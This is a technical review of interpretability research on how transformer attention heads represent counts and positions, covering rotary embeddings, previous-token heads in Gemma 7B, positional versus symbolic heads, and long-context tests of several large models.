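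The open models differ from Haiku in two ways. Haiku's count is already accurate after layer 1, but in every open model the best layer for reading the count came after the first two. In Gemma-3-4B, the best linear probe for the count also has an R² of only 0.491, at layer 18. The Gemma-3 models still predict newlines correctly 64% to 75% of the time, so a weak linear probe doesn't imply that a model can't do the task.

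Sinii and Balagansky don't examine the boundary heads, and their design can't provide evidence about them. Every line is wrapped at 150 characters, so the character count determines the number of characters remaining, and a probe could be detecting either one. This might explain part of the difference in layers, because Haiku's features for the approaching boundary appear about a third of the way through the model. The fixed width also removes the need for a comparison, since a model could learn from the context to break lines near count 150 without matching that count against an earlier newline.

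The same limit applies to *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, in which Chaudhari trained a small transformer on synthetic text with a single line width. The count curve formed during a sudden improvement in the model's predictions. Deleting the subspace that holds the count had no effect early in training and did more damage as the curve took shape. This strengthens the case that the curve matters for the task, but the model never had to handle different line widths in training.

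### A twist score that ignores rotations

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, look at attention heads directly and test whether the findings extend to other ordered quantities in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. Their four tasks involve the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, the row and column of a table cell, and the order of magnitude of a number, but not line breaking.

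For each task, they average the residual stream over all tokens with the same value, such as indentation level 3. They then calculate a twist score for each head in three steps:

1. Measure the distance between every pair of averages in the residual stream.
2. Multiply the averages by the head's W_Q and measure the same distances again.
3. Subtract the correlation between the two sets of distances from 1.

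The highest score of any head in each model was:

| Task | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0.033 | 0.060 | 0.131 |
| Indentation | 0.214 | 0.331 | 0.803 |
| Table row | 0.215 | 0.135 | 0.237 |
| Order of magnitude | 0.210 | 0.288 | 0.724 |

Bassi and Tomar say that for indentation, the twisting is 4 to 10 times stronger in Qwen3-4B than in the Gemma models, but their scores give ratios of 2.4 and 3.8. For order of magnitude, the ratios are 2.5 and 3.4. For table rows, Qwen3-4B scores only slightly higher than the smaller Gemma model.

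The larger problem is that a rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so a head that rotated a curve perfectly would get a twist score of 0. For example, suppose a curve consists of four points at quarter turns around a circle. If W_Q rotates them by any angle, the distances between them stay the same, so the correlation is 1 and the score is 0. If W_Q instead deletes one of the two coordinates and flattens the circle onto a line, the correlation is 0 and the score is 1. A high score therefore indicates that W_Q stretches or flattens the curve unevenly, which is close to the opposite of the clean shift in Haiku.

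Bassi and Tomar's scores also involve only one curve. Bassi and Tomar don't use W_K or compare a second quantity, so their scores contain no offset. In Haiku, the twist relates counts that pass through W_Q to widths that pass through W_K, and the evidence for it is that the two match at unequal values.

Besides computing the twist score, Bassi and Tomar check whether the averages, after multiplication by W_Q, stay in the right order along their main direction. In Qwen3-4B, the heads with high twist scores for indentation keep the order fairly well, with a rank correlation of at least 0.77, where 1 means perfect order in either direction. For order of magnitude, the correlation is at most 0.23. They interpret the indentation result as the same behaviour that Gurnee and colleagues found. But indentation has only six levels, and about one random ordering in ten would reach 0.77. Even perfect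 order would show only that the head can read the quantity, which it can do without shifting anything.

They suggest that rotary embeddings or another architectural feature may explain why Qwen3-4B scores higher. Rotary embeddings can't be the reason, because the Gemma models use them too. The score also uses only W_Q, which is applied before the rotary rotation.

The shape of Haiku's curve doesn't replicate cleanly either. For bracket depth and table columns, Bassi and Tomar find that a single direction holds more than 90% of the variance from the middle layers on, and they regard this as replicating Haiku's curve. But Haiku's count curve needs six directions to reach 95%, and a code that lies mostly along one direction is nearly a straight line, which leaves little curve for a head to rotate. In the bracket results for Gemma-2-2B, depth 0 has its own direction, while depths 2 to 10 are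 almost identical. One value far from a tight cluster is enough to produce a single dominant direction, whether or not the other values are in order. In Haiku, by contrast, the probes for table rows and columns lie on rippled curves like those for character counts.

Order of magnitude fits the pattern worst. It needs four or five directions in every model and shows no clear progression from small to large numbers, although a linear probe can recover it to some extent. Bassi and Tomar propose that the difference depends on whether a single token reveals the quantity. On their account, bracket depth and table column are easy to read from the token, so the model represents them in order from the start, while heads have to construct indentation and table row from several tokens. This explanation doesn't fit bracket depth well, since a closing bracket looks the same at depth 2 and at depth 9.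 Their bracket-depth probes were also right on only 53% to 57% of new tokens, compared with at least 99% of the training data.

They also replace each representation's components along the three main directions with those from another token. Probes then fail, while doing the same with random directions has almost no effect in nearly every case. They note that this shows where the information is concentrated but not whether the model uses it to predict text. The large drop in probe accuracy is unsurprising, because these three directions were the ones that best separated the values.

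The open-model results thus support a fairly general tendency to represent counts along smooth curves, but the twist remains a well-supported finding by Gurnee and colleagues about one model. Testing for it in another model would require text wrapped at several widths, probes for both the count and the width, and a head's W_K as well as its W_Q. Gurnee and colleagues have published maps of the features involved in a line-breaking prompt for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, which could help locate the heads to examine.

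## Rotary embeddings: previous-token heads in Gemma 7B

The boundary head in Haiku has to learn its whole rotation. When distance is measured in tokens, rotary position embeddings supply the part of the rotation that depends on position, so a head only has to learn a constant angle.

### The rotary score

Let R be the matrix that rotates each pair of coordinates by that pair's frequency. RoPE replaces the query q_i with R^i q_i and the key k_j with R^j k_j. Apart from the usual scaling constant, the score is their dot product:

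s_ij = (R^i q_i)^T (R^j k_j) = q_i^T R^(j−i) k_j

The second step works because the transpose of a rotation is the reverse rotation, so the i turns of the query cancel i of the j turns of the key. The positions appear only in the exponent j − i, which is the offset with its sign reversed. A given query and key, as they are before RoPE acts, therefore get the same score at positions 3 and 2 as at positions 3,003 and 3,002.

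For a single pair with frequency ω, let φ be the angle from the query to the key before RoPE acts. The pair's contribution is then

|q_i| |k_j| cos(φ − ω(i − j))

and the full score is the sum over all pairs. The cosine peaks at an offset of φ/ω. To attend k tokens back, a head therefore needs φ = kω in every pair that it uses.

Suppose a pair of dimensions turns by 1 radian per token and, before rotation, every key points at angle 0 and every query at −1. At position 10, RoPE turns the query to 9 radians. It also turns the key at position 9 to 9 radians, so the two line up, while the keys at positions 8 and 10 are each one radian away. At position 900, the query turns to 899 radians and lines up with the key at position 899. The weights only need to set the one-radian gap, which is the same at every position, because RoPE supplies the rotation that depends on position.

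The gap also has to be the same for every token. If the direction of the queries or keys varied between tokens, φ would vary and so would the distance. In some heads, this variation makes the distance depend on the token being read, but a previous-token head has to map all tokens to nearly the same query and key.

The peak is at φ/ω, so halving every frequency should double the distance. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026) found evidence for this in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*. They trained a two-layer transformer on eight pairs of items and labels followed by a query item, where the fifth pair always held the answer. On sequences with 16 pairs, the model still attended the same number of tokens back. When they halved the frequencies without retraining, its attention moved towards the middle of the longer sequence.

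This rescaling, called position interpolation, is a common way to extend a model to longer texts. By the same formula, it would make a previous-token head attend two tokens back. Wu and colleagues found that the rescaling lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on short arithmetic problems, even at lengths the model could already handle, but they did not trace the loss to particular heads.

### What a single rotary head can do

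Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* that for any non-zero query and any distance r, some key gives the highest score at distance r. If the query is ψ, that key is R^r ψ. Each pair of coordinates then contributes its squared length times cos(ω(r − (i − j))), and every cosine equals 1 at offset r. As with sinusoidal embeddings, no other offset gives exactly the same total.

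The token with the highest score may lead by only a tiny margin, so a second theorem deals with the attention weights. It covers the previous-token pattern and the diagonal pattern, in which each token attends to itself. For either pattern, and for any text length N and tolerance ε, there is a rotary head that puts more than 1 − ε of every token's attention on the right token. For the previous-token pattern, the proof gives every token the query ψ and the key Rψ. Making ψ longer widens every margin, so the weight on wrong tokens shrinks towards zero.

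The theorem uses the word "learn", but its proof shows only that such weights exist. The proof uses a single pair of coordinates, where aliasing would make extremely long vectors necessary. Much shorter vectors are enough with more pairs.

Barbero and colleagues also prove that a head without position encoding cannot learn either pattern. Their counterexample is a text with a beginning-of-sequence token followed by two copies of another token. The copies have identical keys, so the last token gives them equal scores, and neither can receive more than half of its attention.

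This proof assumes a single head that receives only the tokens' own vectors. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that a model with several layers can get around the result, because earlier heads can write position into the residual stream. They consider the single-head case relevant because Gemma 7B has previous-token heads in its first layer, where no earlier head can supply position. If Yedidia is right that the early previous-token heads in GPT-2 small penalise tokens matching the current one, those heads also have trouble with repeated tokens, unlike a rotary head that treats all tokens alike.

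RoPE's designers argued that it makes scores decay with distance, but a key can be chosen so that its score peaks at any given distance. Barbero and colleagues also show that random queries and keys have an average score of zero at every distance. However, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention* that scores favour nearby tokens on average, under conditions that they checked in a trained 7-billion-parameter model.

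### Heads 5 and 8 in Gemma's first layer

Gemma 7B, an open language model from Google, has 16 heads per layer. Each query and key has 256 dimensions, which form 128 pairs that rotate at frequencies from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000. A pair's contribution to the attention score is at most the length of its query part times the length of its key part. Barbero and colleagues therefore averaged these lengths over ten Shakespeare quotations to see which frequencies the model uses.

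In every layer, the slowest pairs had by far the longest vectors. Fast pairs were noticeable mainly in the first and last layers. In the first layer, heads 5 and 8 had unusually large magnitudes at the highest frequencies, especially in the keys. Head 5 was a diagonal head and head 8 was a previous-token head. The value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate, were spread evenly across frequencies, which suggests that the rotation causes the uneven use of frequencies in the queries and keys.

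The last layer also contains a diagonal head. Its purpose is unclear, since the residual stream already carries each token's vector forward. Barbero and colleagues suggest that the head may be a training "bug".

To test whether the learned weights resemble the proof, they compared each score with the maximum that the lengths of the query and key allow. If every pair had exactly the correct angle, the score for the target token would equal this maximum. The table gives the range of scores over six consecutive tokens, as a share of the maximum.

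| Score for | Head 5 (diagonal) | Head 8 (previous token) |
|---|---|---|
| the current token | 70% to 81% | −1% to 8% |
| the previous token | 17% to 45% | 18% to 45% |

Head 5 comes close to the construction, in which queries and keys are equal. Head 8 fits it much less well. Its scores for the previous token, which it is supposed to find, are no nearer the maximum than those of head 5, which is supposed to ignore that token. Barbero and colleagues expected a larger gap between score and maximum for head 8, because a separate rotation in each pair of dimensions is harder to learn than equality. The maximum may also be slightly wrong for head 8. Their table gives a maximum for the first token, which has no predecessor, so they seem to have used each token's own key rather than the previous token's.

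Head 8 still works well. Over these tokens, the previous token's score exceeds the current token's by at least 10.6, which gives it at least about 40,000 times as much weight. The measurements show that the head finds offset one reliably and mostly with fast pairs, but not that the angle in each pair equals that pair's frequency.

### The angle in other models

Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, measured the angle between the average query and the average key of each head in Phi-1, a small Microsoft model that applies RoPE to 16 pairs per head. In the fastest pair, which turns by 1 radian per token, the heads with the longest vectors had an angle of about 1 radian, the angle a previous-token head needs.

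Barbero and colleagues also checked Llama 3.1 8B, but they do not report a previous-token head in that model. They found the same preference for slow pairs, and a diagonal head in the last layer that relies on the fastest pairs.

In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 500 long texts through Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and looked for heads that give at least 10% of their attention, on average, to one fixed offset. All three models had such heads at offsets below five. On texts of random tokens, most of these heads gave that offset at least half as much attention, on average, as they had on the original texts, and many gave it more.

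Cheng and colleagues also explain how a head can give different tokens nearly the same query. In each model, either the queries or the keys of these heads were almost identical across tokens, with one direction accounting for more than 90% of their squared length on average. In the first layer of Gemma and Llama, this happens because the token embeddings share a common component. They lie roughly on a cone around one axis, and W_Q and W_K mostly extract the position along that axis. Qwen2.5 adds a constant vector to every query and key, and Cheng and colleagues attribute the effect in that model to the large size of these vectors.

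They conclude that the heads are "intrinsic" to the architecture. The random texts show that the pattern doesn't depend on the prompt, but training still has to produce the constant directions and angles. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, Wu and colleagues found that the frequencies contributed nearly equally before training and that their contributions became concentrated only afterwards.

### A head that looks for an apostrophe one token back

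One head in Gemma 7B combines distance with content. At a token that follows an apostrophe, such as the "m" in "I'm", it attends to the apostrophe. Everywhere else, it attends to the beginning-of-sequence token.

The beginning-of-sequence token scores about 2 and an apostrophe one token back scores about 7, so the apostrophe gets roughly 150 times the weight. All other scores lie between about 0 and −12.

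Barbero and colleagues trace the default choice to a single slow pair, which turns by about 0.0002 radians per token. Before scaling, the pair contributes −85.5 for an ordinary token and +24.9 for the beginning-of-sequence token. Dividing by 16, the square root of the key's dimension, gives −5.3 and +1.6, so this pair supplies most of the default token's score. The pair turns by only about a quarter of a circle over Gemma's context of 8,000 tokens, and putting the paper's vectors into the cosine formula shows that its contribution stays below −85 for ordinary tokens and above 20 for the beginning-of-sequence token at every distance in that range.

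The fast pairs are also active in this head, and they can detect the apostrophe because a pair's contribution depends on both the angle and the length of the key. If only apostrophes have long keys in the fast pairs, the angle restricts the head to offset one and the length restricts it to apostrophes. Barbero and colleagues do not separate these two effects, but the scores fit this reading.

### Fast pairs for distance, slow pairs for content

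As in the sinusoidal construction, a sharp peak at offset one needs fast pairs, because slow ones barely distinguish neighbouring tokens. Matching by content needs slow pairs, because a head that looks for an earlier mention of a name should find it whether it is 5 or 500 tokens back. In the fastest pair, a match would score positively at some distances and negatively at others, whereas the slowest pair turns by just 0.05 radians over 500 tokens. But Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with a single frequency, however slow, can't attend reliably to a particular token by its content in a long enough text, because some order of the tokens will rotate the wrong one into alignment with the query.

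To test the division of labour, they trained versions of Gemma 2B from scratch with some pairs left unrotated. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on Wikipedia and on FlanV2, a collection of instruction-following examples.

| Pairs left unrotated | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| none (standard RoPE) | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
| slowest quarter | 4.4414 | 6.4422 |
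| fastest quarter | 4.4592 | 6.4683 |
| slowest three quarters | 4.5302 | 6.5111 |
| all | 4.8594 | 6.6429 |

Position clearly matters, since the model with no rotation does worst. But stopping the fastest quarter of pairs does little harm, and on Wikipedia the model does slightly better than with standard RoPE. The fastest remaining pair turns by 0.1 radians per token, which is enough for a previous-token head if the product of its query and key lengths is about 90 times as large. A model trained from scratch can learn such vectors, so the experiment doesn't show that previous-token heads need the very highest frequencies.

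The gain from stopping the slowest quarter is also small, at 0.005 nats on Wikipedia and 0.0001 on FlanV2. *LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard deviation of about 0.001 to 0.002 nats across training runs of a 217-million-parameter model with different random seeds. If Gemma 2B varies by a similar amount, the FlanV2 gain is indistinguishable from chance. The same paper gives the idea some support, since stopping the slowest quarter helped slightly at every model size it compared, from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters, except the smallest.

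Karypis and colleagues then made the frequencies learnable, with one set shared by all heads. At every model size and with every seed, the fast pairs stayed close to their standard frequencies, the middle pairs slowed down, and the slow pairs' frequencies moved towards zero. Training thus produced a similar division without anyone choosing which pairs to stop. The resulting models predicted text better than models with standard RoPE at all five sizes.

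### Slow pairs also carry position

The division between position and content is not clean. Wu and colleagues argue that a slow pair still encodes distance, only more gradually. In their theory, a pair can order distances only during its first half turn, because after that the cosine starts to rise again. If a task needs information from up to W tokens back, the best frequency is therefore π/W, the fastest that takes at least W tokens to complete half a turn.

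They tested this on synthetic sequences of 4,096 tokens, divided into blocks whose tokens shared a hidden value plus noise. The task was always to retrieve the token 16 positions back, and only the block length varied, from 32 to 2,048. The trained model's average frequency was inversely proportional to block length, with a constant of 3.02, where the theory predicts π. The distance alone therefore didn't determine the frequencies, presumably because many neighbouring tokens in a long block carry similar information. A dependency exactly one token wide would require the fastest pair available.

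The models of Karypis and colleagues fit this theory in an unexpected way. In each model, one pair contributed much more than the others and lowered scores steadily with distance. This pair completed a full turn over about 2.2 times the training length, close to the factor of 2 that the theory gives if useful information extends over the whole text.

Jonasson had found pairs with a similar function in models with fixed frequencies and called them rotary offset features. Here "offset" means an amount subtracted from the score, not a distance. Such a pair's contribution never returns to its starting value within the context length T. This requires the pair to turn less than once in T tokens and the angle φ to exceed π + ωT/2. In Phi-1, Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, between 92% and 100% of the pairs with unusually long keys were slow enough to meet the first condition. The slow pair in Gemma's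 apostrophe head meets both conditions, and its φ for ordinary tokens is about 4.06 radians, above the bound of 3.96.

A head in Phi-1 that attends to the nearest few tokens would also attend to some distant ones without its slow pairs. The strongest of these turns by about 2 radians over the full context of 2,048 tokens. Over the first 50 tokens, it lowers all scores by nearly the same amount, which has almost no effect on the softmax output. Further back, the faster pairs sometimes come close to their starting values again, and the slow pair lowers the scores at those distances. Slow circles have the same role in the sinusoidal construction.

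In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) swapped blocks of tokens in a prompt and recorded whether attention stayed in place or moved with the tokens. They tested every head and frequency in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3 families. At low frequencies, attention followed the tokens, and at moderately high frequencies it stayed in place. At the very highest frequencies, however, it was often nearly uniform.

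This seems to conflict with head 8 in Gemma 7B, but the method may explain the difference. Urrutia and colleagues averaged the attention within each block, which could hide a peak at offset one because the fastest pair completes a turn about every six tokens. Their training experiments agree better with Barbero and colleagues. A one-layer transformer with a single frequency learned to retrieve a token by its position only when the frequency was fairly high, and by its content only when the frequency was low.

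### One turn of each pair is often enough

The fast pairs alias, and where the slow pairs don't fully suppress this, the head attends to the wrong tokens. *WavePrune* (Du, Huang et al., 2026) shows the effect in Qwen3-8B. Head 20 in the model's first layer is a previous-token head, but on texts of 4,096 tokens a considerable part of its attention goes to other fixed offsets much further back. On a plot of the attention weights, these offsets appear as faint lines, called "ghost" sub-diagonals, parallel to the main one.

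Du and colleagues prove that if all tokens have the same query and the same key, infinitely many offsets have scores as close to the highest as one likes. This is compatible with the theorem by Barbero and colleagues that a rotary head can reach any precision, because they fix the length of the text and then choose vectors with large enough norms for it, whereas Du and colleagues fix the vectors and let the text grow. A head with given weights is therefore only reliable up to some text length.

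WavePrune removes the repeated turns by setting a pair's contribution to zero at offsets longer than the pair's wavelength. A pair that turns by 1 radian per token then affects only the scores of the current token and the six before it, while pairs that turn more slowly affect tokens further back. In the Qwen3-8B head, the ghost lines disappeared and the line at offset one remained.

Du and colleagues applied this to five trained models without retraining them and tested them on HELMET, a set of long-context tasks. The average score of Qwen3-8B rose from 35.7 to 40.0, and those of three other models rose by 0.5 to 1.2 points. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 38.2 to 35.2. When they varied the cut-off for Qwen3-8B, the score was highest at slightly less than one full turn. Much shorter cut-offs lowered it severely, and longer ones did not improve it further.

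A controlled experiment links the improvement to attention at short distances. Du and colleagues trained small models on sequences of 2,048 tokens in which each term is the sum of the previous four, modulo 1,000, so only the last four tokens matter. When tested on sequences of 4,096 tokens, the model with WavePrune kept 82.8% of its attention on nearby tokens, compared with 76.7% without it, and its prediction loss was much lower.

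These results separate the first turn of each RoPE pair from the later turns that usually come with it. The first turn gives a previous-token head the scores it needs, which depend on the offset and change quickly near offset one. The head doesn't need the later turns, which mostly make distant tokens compete with the one it should attend to. The drop in Llama 3.1 8B shows that this doesn't hold for every trained model, and Du and colleagues leave the reasons for such differences to future work.

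## Heads that take the distance from the token they are reading

The weights of a previous-token head fix its offset at one. A rotary head's score peaks at an offset that depends on the angle between query and key before rotation, and this angle can vary with the attending token. If the tokens "4" and "7" have suitably different queries, the same head can attend four tokens back from "4" and seven tokens back from "7". Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, trained a small transformer on a task that requires this kind of token-dependent offset, and a second one on a matching task that requires no counting.

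### Counting back and matching letters

In the number task, the input is a row of letters followed by a row of numbers. The last number gives how many tokens to step back, the number found there gives the next step, and so on until a step lands on a letter, which is the answer. A short example is:

p q r s 3 1 4 2

The 1 is two steps back from the final 2, the 3 is one step back from the 1, and "q" is three steps back from the 3.

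The trained model solves such chains from the far end. In each layer, a number token copies the letter it points to, if there is a letter there yet. Urrutia and colleagues call this operation selective indexing. In the example it takes three layers:

| | Token 5 | Token 6 | Token 7 | Token 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| After one layer | q | 1 | r | 2 |
| After two layers | q | q | r | 2 |
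| After three layers | q | q | r | q |

In a four-step example from the trained model, the last token already attended to the right position in layers 1 and 2, but it copied nothing until layer 3, when the letter had reached that position.

The letter task has the same chain structure, but each token is a pair of characters. The second letter of a pair matches the first of the next pair in the chain. In "c7 e2 gc dg ad", the final "ad" leads to "dg", then "gc", then "c7", which is the answer.

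Both tasks use inputs of 17 tokens, chains of one to four steps and a vocabulary of about 130 tokens. Each model has 12 layers, a residual stream of 128 dimensions and rotary embeddings with 64 pairs per head. It has only one head per layer, which makes it easier to tell what each head does.

### Telling positional heads from symbolic ones

To classify the heads, Urrutia and colleagues use the swap test from their 2025 study, but swap two single tokens instead of blocks. The positional score is the cosine similarity between the attention weights on the two tokens before and after the swap. The symbolic score compares the weights after the swap with the earlier weights in exchanged order. Both scores are averages over many swaps, and swaps of tokens that received very different amounts of attention count more.

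Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.8 and another a weight of 0.1. If the weights stay at the same positions when the tokens swap places, the positional score is 1 and the symbolic score is 0.25. If the weights move with the tokens, the scores are reversed.

A head can do well on both tests only if it attends almost evenly to all tokens. Urrutia and colleagues proved this in the 2025 study and call it the exclusion principle. If replacing the token at a position doesn't change that position's attention score, and moving a token to another position doesn't change the token's score, then any two tokens must have the same score. For heads that come close to passing both tests, the theorem limits how much their attention scores can vary.

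Both scores started high in the number and letter tasks, because a network with random weights attends almost evenly. Accuracy reached its maximum only once the heads had become "pure", with one score high and the other low. The number task produced both positional and symbolic heads, and the letter task produced only symbolic ones.

The number model mastered chains of one step first, then two, three and four, as successive positional heads formed. The letter model learned all four lengths at nearly the same time. Urrutia and colleagues attribute this to the letter model's last symbolic head, in layer 11, which chains of every length needed. The timing fits their account of what the heads do, but timing alone can't show that purity causes the accuracy.

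### One key direction and a query angle for each number

Urrutia and colleagues also prove that a single rotary head can do selective indexing, using one pair of coordinates that turns by ω radians per token:

1. Every token, whatever it is, gets the same key v.
2. The number m gets the query v turned back by mω.

After the rotary rotation, the query at position i points the same way as the key at position i − m. If v has length 1, the attention score is

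s_ij = cos(ω(i − j − m))

This is the score of a fixed-offset head with k replaced by m, the number at the attending position. For example, the token "4" at position 20 has a query rotated back by 4ω and then forward by 20ω, so it lines up with the key at position 16. The keys carry no information about content, so the head selects tokens to attend to only by their position.

The "selective" part comes from the values the head copies. The head adds a letter to the stream at twice the strength of the number already there, so the model outputs the letter. When the head attends to a number, it adds nothing. Letters have the query v itself, so they attend to themselves and stay as they are.

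No purely symbolic head can do this in one layer. Swapping two letters in the input can change which letter is m tokens back, but a purely symbolic head would still produce the same output.

The letter task needs the opposite arrangement. The construction spaces the eight letters evenly around a circle. It gives each token a key for its first letter and each pair of letters a query for its second letter. If the circle doesn't turn with position, the score is highest wherever the letters match, at any distance.

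### How closely the trained model matches

For layer 1 of the number model, Urrutia and colleagues plot the queries and keys on the rotary pair that contributes most to the attention. The keys cluster in one direction and the queries of different numbers are spread around the circle, as in the construction. The plot covers only one input, and they report no measurement of how closely each query's angle matches its number.

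They do report which frequencies the heads in each layer use, as an average over the pairs weighted by use. In radians per token, the averages are:

| Layer | Number task | Letter task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.087 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.87 | 0.003 to 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.004 |
| 5 to 11 | 0.004 to 0.006 | 0.003 to 0.005 |

The number model uses fast pairs in its first four layers, one layer for each step of the longest chains. After that it mostly needs to preserve the answer, which symbolic heads can do with slow pairs.

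These frequencies suggest that the trained heads don't rely on a single pair. A pair that turns by 0.87 radians per token completes a turn every 7.3 tokens, while the numbers go up to 16. On that pair alone, the queries for 1 and 8 would be only 0.22 radians apart, and a token seven places from the target would score 0.976, against the target's 1. If the head weighted the three fastest pairs equally, the same token would score 0.75, making the margin ten times as large. Cheng and colleagues likewise attribute the fixed-offset peaks in full-size language models to several high- and medium-frequency pairs that add up at one offset.

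The 2025 study by Urrutia and colleagues tested the one-circle mechanism more directly, using its one-layer, single-frequency models. Each input had 32 tokens and a query. In the index task, the query was a number giving a position counted from the start of the text, and in the retrieval task it was a symbol to match. They trained a separate model for each of ten frequencies, from no rotation to one full turn over the text. The models learned the index task only at fairly high frequencies and the retrieval task only at low ones. During training on the index task, the keys gathered in one direction while the queries spread out to encode the different positions, as in the construction.

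When the frequency was too low for indexing, accuracy was worst for answers in the middle of the text. A token in the middle has close competitors on both sides, while a token at either end has them on only one. In retrieval, when the frequency was too high, accuracy was best in the middle.

### Why one circle fails on long texts

With only one circle, the margin between the target and its closest competitor shrinks as the text gets longer, whatever the frequency:

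1. Mark the angles of n positions on the circle. The n gaps between neighbouring marks add up to 2π, so at least one gap is no larger than 2π/n.
2. The two positions on either side of that gap are some number of tokens t apart. A shift of t tokens therefore turns the circle by a whole number of turns, give or take 2π/n.
3. A token t places from the target scores at least cos(2π/n), while the target scores 1.
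4. Since 1 − cos x is never more than x²/2, the margin is at most 2π²/n².

The third step works only if the text contains a token t places from the target. It always does when the target is the first or last token. For a target in the middle, the same argument works with about half as many positions and gives a limit about four times as large, which still shrinks with the square of the length.

Rotating more slowly doesn't avoid the limit, because the margin also can't exceed 1 − cos ω, the difference in score between the target and the token beside it.

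Matching symbols on a circle that doesn't turn has no such limit. With eight letters, neighbouring letters are 45 degrees apart and the margin is 1 − cos(2π/8), or 0.29, at any length. The table compares the two cases. Its third column gives the smallest scale (the factor that multiplies all scores) at which a number head could put 99% of its attention on the target.

| Tokens | Largest possible margin, number task | Scale needed for 99% | Margin for eight letters, no rotation |
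|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.068 | 67 | 0.29 |
| 32 | 0.019 | 240 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.0020 | 2,300 | 0.29 |
| 850 | 0.000027 | 168,000 | 0.29 |

If the letter circle turns by θ radians per token, the match weakens with distance. Urrutia and colleagues bound the margin at a distance of n tokens by 1 − cos(2π/8 − nθ). For 0.0027 radians per token, the average in layer 2 of their letter model, this gives 0.26 at 17 tokens and 0.13 at 100. The margin also shrinks as the alphabet grows. With A symbols and no rotation, it is about 2π²/A², the same formula with the size of the alphabet in place of the length of the text.

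This limit applies only to a single circle, and in the construction by Kong and colleagues, a head keeps a constant margin on longer texts by using a few more frequencies. Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia (2026), in *Indexing*, prove more generally that one small softmax layer, whose number of parameters doesn't grow with n, can look up the i-th of n bits when the index i comes last. Their setting lets the position code be chosen freely, so it could be a parabola instead of a circle.

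### Longer inputs in small models

To test the trained models on longer inputs, Urrutia and colleagues inserted extra tokens in front of the part that contained the answer. The chains stayed the same length and difficulty, and the model could ignore the extra tokens. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy up to an input length of 850, about 50 times the length in training. The number model hardly generalised.

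The two bounds predict this order, and Urrutia and colleagues point out that the accuracy curves resemble those of the bounds. But the bounds don't fully explain the letter model's success. At 0.0027 radians per token, the bound for symbol matching falls to zero at about 290 tokens, because by then a wrong letter has rotated into the place of the right one. The letter model was still accurate at almost three times that length, so its heads must also use slower pairs or some other arrangement.

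The bound on positions doesn't fully explain the number model's failure either, because each of its heads could use 64 pairs. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) trained a one-layer rotary model with a single head and 32 pairs to copy the token a fixed distance back. They trained it only on texts of 8 to 16 tokens, but for a distance of two it was still 100% accurate at 48 tokens. They calculate that when all pairs are weighted equally, tokens four or more places from the target score at most 67% to 79% of the maximum, depending on the range of frequencies.

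The attention peak of such a head still weakens as the sequence gets longer, because each extra token takes a small share of the softmax. For a distance of two, the peak weight fell from 0.83 at 12 tokens to 0.69 at 48, although the peak stayed at the correct position. Urrutia and colleagues note that this dilution affects symbolic heads too.

Singh and colleagues also tried a simple version of selective indexing, in which the last token is one of two markers that mean "one back" or "three back". A single head learned to do this perfectly on texts of the training length. For "three back", the score from the average query and key peaked at offset three, as the construction requires. For "one back", it peaked at the current token. Singh and colleagues find the same peak in heads trained only on a distance of one, where a content term lowers the current token's score so that the previous token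 has the highest score. Yedidia's explanation of the early heads in GPT-2 small is similar.

The number task is harder than this because it has 16 distances instead of two, and an error at any step of a chain can make the answer wrong. All its training inputs also had 17 tokens, so training never penalised a false peak further back than that. The number model's failure on longer texts could be due to any of these differences, or to aliasing among the few fast pairs it mainly used.

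### Tests on large language models

Urrutia and colleagues then gave one-step versions of both tasks to OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. The prompts explained the rule and included worked examples, and the models had to answer with a single token, without reasoning first. The table shows the share of correct answers for different numbers of tokens before the query.

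| Tokens | GPT 5.4, number | GPT 5.4, letter | GPT 5.5, number | GPT 5.5, letter | Sonnet 3.7, number | Sonnet 3.7, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 32 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

All three scored below 0.5 on the number task at 32 tokens and below 0.1 at 100 tokens, but they still scored 0.66 or higher on the letter task at 100 tokens. Urrutia and colleagues take this as evidence that their analysis captures something about large models.

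The choice of models favoured this result. Models had to score at least 85% on the letter task at length 16, but there was no minimum score for the number task. This excluded Qwen 3.6 Plus, GPT 4.1 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. Models also had to answer without writing out their reasoning, which excluded Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

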